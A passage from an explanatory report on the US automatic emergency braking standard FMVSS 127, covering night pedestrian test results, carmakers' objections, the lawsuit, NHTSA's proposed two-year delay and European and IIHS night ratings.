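| Mazda CX-90 | 60 / 60 | 55 / 55 | 60 / 65 |

Cars reached the top speed in 8 of 18 low-beam tests, 15 of 18 high-beam tests and 16 of 18 matching daytime tests. High beams removed almost all of the night-time loss. The table makes some cars look better than they were, because a few hit the dummy at 10 km/h but avoided it at higher speeds. Only the Corolla avoided it at every speed tested.

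#### The makers' case

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, argued that a rule against any contact is impracticable and will cause more needless braking. It asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass with five successes in seven runs. NHTSA (2024) refused both requests.

Requiring only five clean runs out of seven would have been a very lenient test. A car that hits the dummy in 30% of runs has a 65% chance of passing it, compared with 17% if it must complete five clean runs out of five. But the makers have a point when they object to demanding perfection. If NHTSA tests a model 100 times across all the scenarios, a car that succeeds in 99% of runs has only a 37% chance of getting through without a hit. To have a 95% chance, it would need to fail no more than about once in 2,000 runs.

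Makers would have to build in a margin because the moment of braking varies. The Alliance pointed to agency tests in which it varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 60 km/h the car covers 2.5 m in that time, so a maker would have to set the brakes to act that much earlier than a perfectly consistent system would need. Braking earlier means acting on weaker evidence, which makes false alarms more likely.

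The standard includes only two checks for needless braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. These checks would catch a system that brakes for everything, but they are a poor measure of how often a car brakes for shadows in a year of night driving.

NHTSA answered that the Corolla had met the requirements despite costing less than the average new car. It did meet the pedestrian requirements, but in the tests with a vehicle ahead, it hit the target in three of five runs when both cars were travelling at 80 km/h, 12 m apart, and the one in front braked hard. NHTSA also argued that it is allowed to force makers to develop better technology, so it can set requirements that no existing car fully meets.

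NHTSA records that the thermal-camera maker Adasky and the lidar maker Luminar considered the no-contact rule achievable, while three other suppliers, ZF, Aptiv and Hyundai Mobis, did not. Adasky and Luminar stood to sell more sensors under a strict rule. NHTSA expected most cars to need only better software, and 5% to need a radar as well. It estimated a total annual cost of $354 million, with at least 362 lives saved and 24,321 injuries prevented or reduced each year.

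#### The lawsuit and the delay

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) challenged the rule in a federal appeals court on 17 January 2025. Its president had called NHTSA's refusal to change course "a disastrous decision", according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The new Trump administration asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule, and the court agreed in February 2025. In March 2026 the government told the court that it was preparing a two-year extension.

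NHTSA proposed the extension on 24 November 2026. Large makers would have until September 2031 instead of September 2029, and small ones until September 2032. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* quotes NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The announcement cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It doesn't include the models' names, test speeds or failure rates, so outsiders can't compare these cars with the six from 2023.

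NHTSA's position has changed a good deal since November 2024, when it described rapid progress and called the 2029 deadline practicable. Its main example then was an IIHS test in which a car approaches a stationary car at 70 km/h. The share of models that avoided a collision in every run had risen from 10% to 56% in a year. But progress in avoiding vehicles doesn't guarantee progress in avoiding pedestrians in the dark.

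Safety groups oppose the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) points out that carmakers already had more than five years and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The group also finds it odd that the government is delaying this rule while speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also need automatic braking.

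The 90% figure is weak evidence that makers are ready, because it largely reflects a voluntary pledge from 2016 that required little. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a car qualified if it slowed by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The tests used a vehicle as the target, so a car could qualify without detecting pedestrians. IIHS adds that many current systems do much better.

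If NHTSA's estimate is right, the standard would eventually save about 362 lives for each model year built to it, so a delay of two model years would mean up to about 720 more deaths over the lifetime of those cars. The real number should be lower, because many makers will improve their cars anyway.

The 2023 results suggest that the low-light problem is real, but it doesn't justify delaying the whole standard, because most of the six cars already passed the comparable daytime and high-beam tests. NHTSA's original proposal gave makers an extra year for some of the faster tests in the dark. The agency could do something similar now by keeping the 2029 deadline for most tests and delaying only the hardest low-beam ones. The public has 60 days from publication to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final decision.

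The proposal would also add a way to check that a car detects its own malfunctions and warns the driver. The standard already requires this warning, including when dirt blocks a sensor, but in 2024 NHTSA refused to specify a test for it.

Under either deadline, the standard would still require tests of braking for other vehicles only in daylight, even though the Fords in the BlueCruise crashes hit stationary cars at night. In NHTSA's trials, darkness made almost no difference to four of the six models. But at 60 km/h, the F-150 Lightning avoided a stopped car in two of five daytime runs and hit it in all three night runs.

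### Night ratings in Europe and the United States

Safety ratings can push carmakers to improve before a law requires it, because a poor score makes a car harder to sell. IIHS has tested automatic braking for pedestrians since 2019 and later added night tests. It published separate ratings for day and night until 2024. Its ratings now put more emphasis on night, and it says carmakers are improving their systems in response.

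The federal government's ratings are further behind. In December 2024 NHTSA decided to add pedestrian braking to its New Car Assessment Program, starting with 2026 models. NHTSA (2025) then postponed the change by one model year.

Euro NCAP began testing pedestrian braking at night in 2018, before IIHS did. Its night tests with a crossing pedestrian have generally used street lamps, which makes them closer to a city street, whereas IIHS tests low and high beams on an unlit track, which is closer to a country road. A car could do well in one test and badly in the other, so the scores aren't interchangeable.

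Euro NCAP has also given partial credit to cars that slow down but don't stop in time. This is sensible, since a pedestrian hit at 10 mph is far more likely to survive than one hit at 35 mph. FMVSS 127 counts both as failures. The drawback of partial credit is that a car can use good results at low speeds to offset not reacting at all at higher ones.

### No official test with a covered sign

None of these American or European tests deliberately includes a partly covered sign. The American standard and the IIHS ratings test braking, not sign reading. The European speed-assistance rules use real signs but don't count errors against the car when leaves, snow or dirt cover part of a sign. Cars on Euro NCAP's long road drives will pass some covered signs by chance, but they won't all pass the same sign with the same digit hidden.

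A track test would be cheap. Testers could cover the left half of the first digit on one 30 sign, hang a branch half a metre in front of another, and drive past both signs by day and at night on low beams. The car should have no stored speed limit for the road. Testers shouldn't require it to read every sign, since a covered digit may be unreadable to anyone. The car should pass if it displays no limit or marks its guess as uncertain, and fail if it confidently displays 80.
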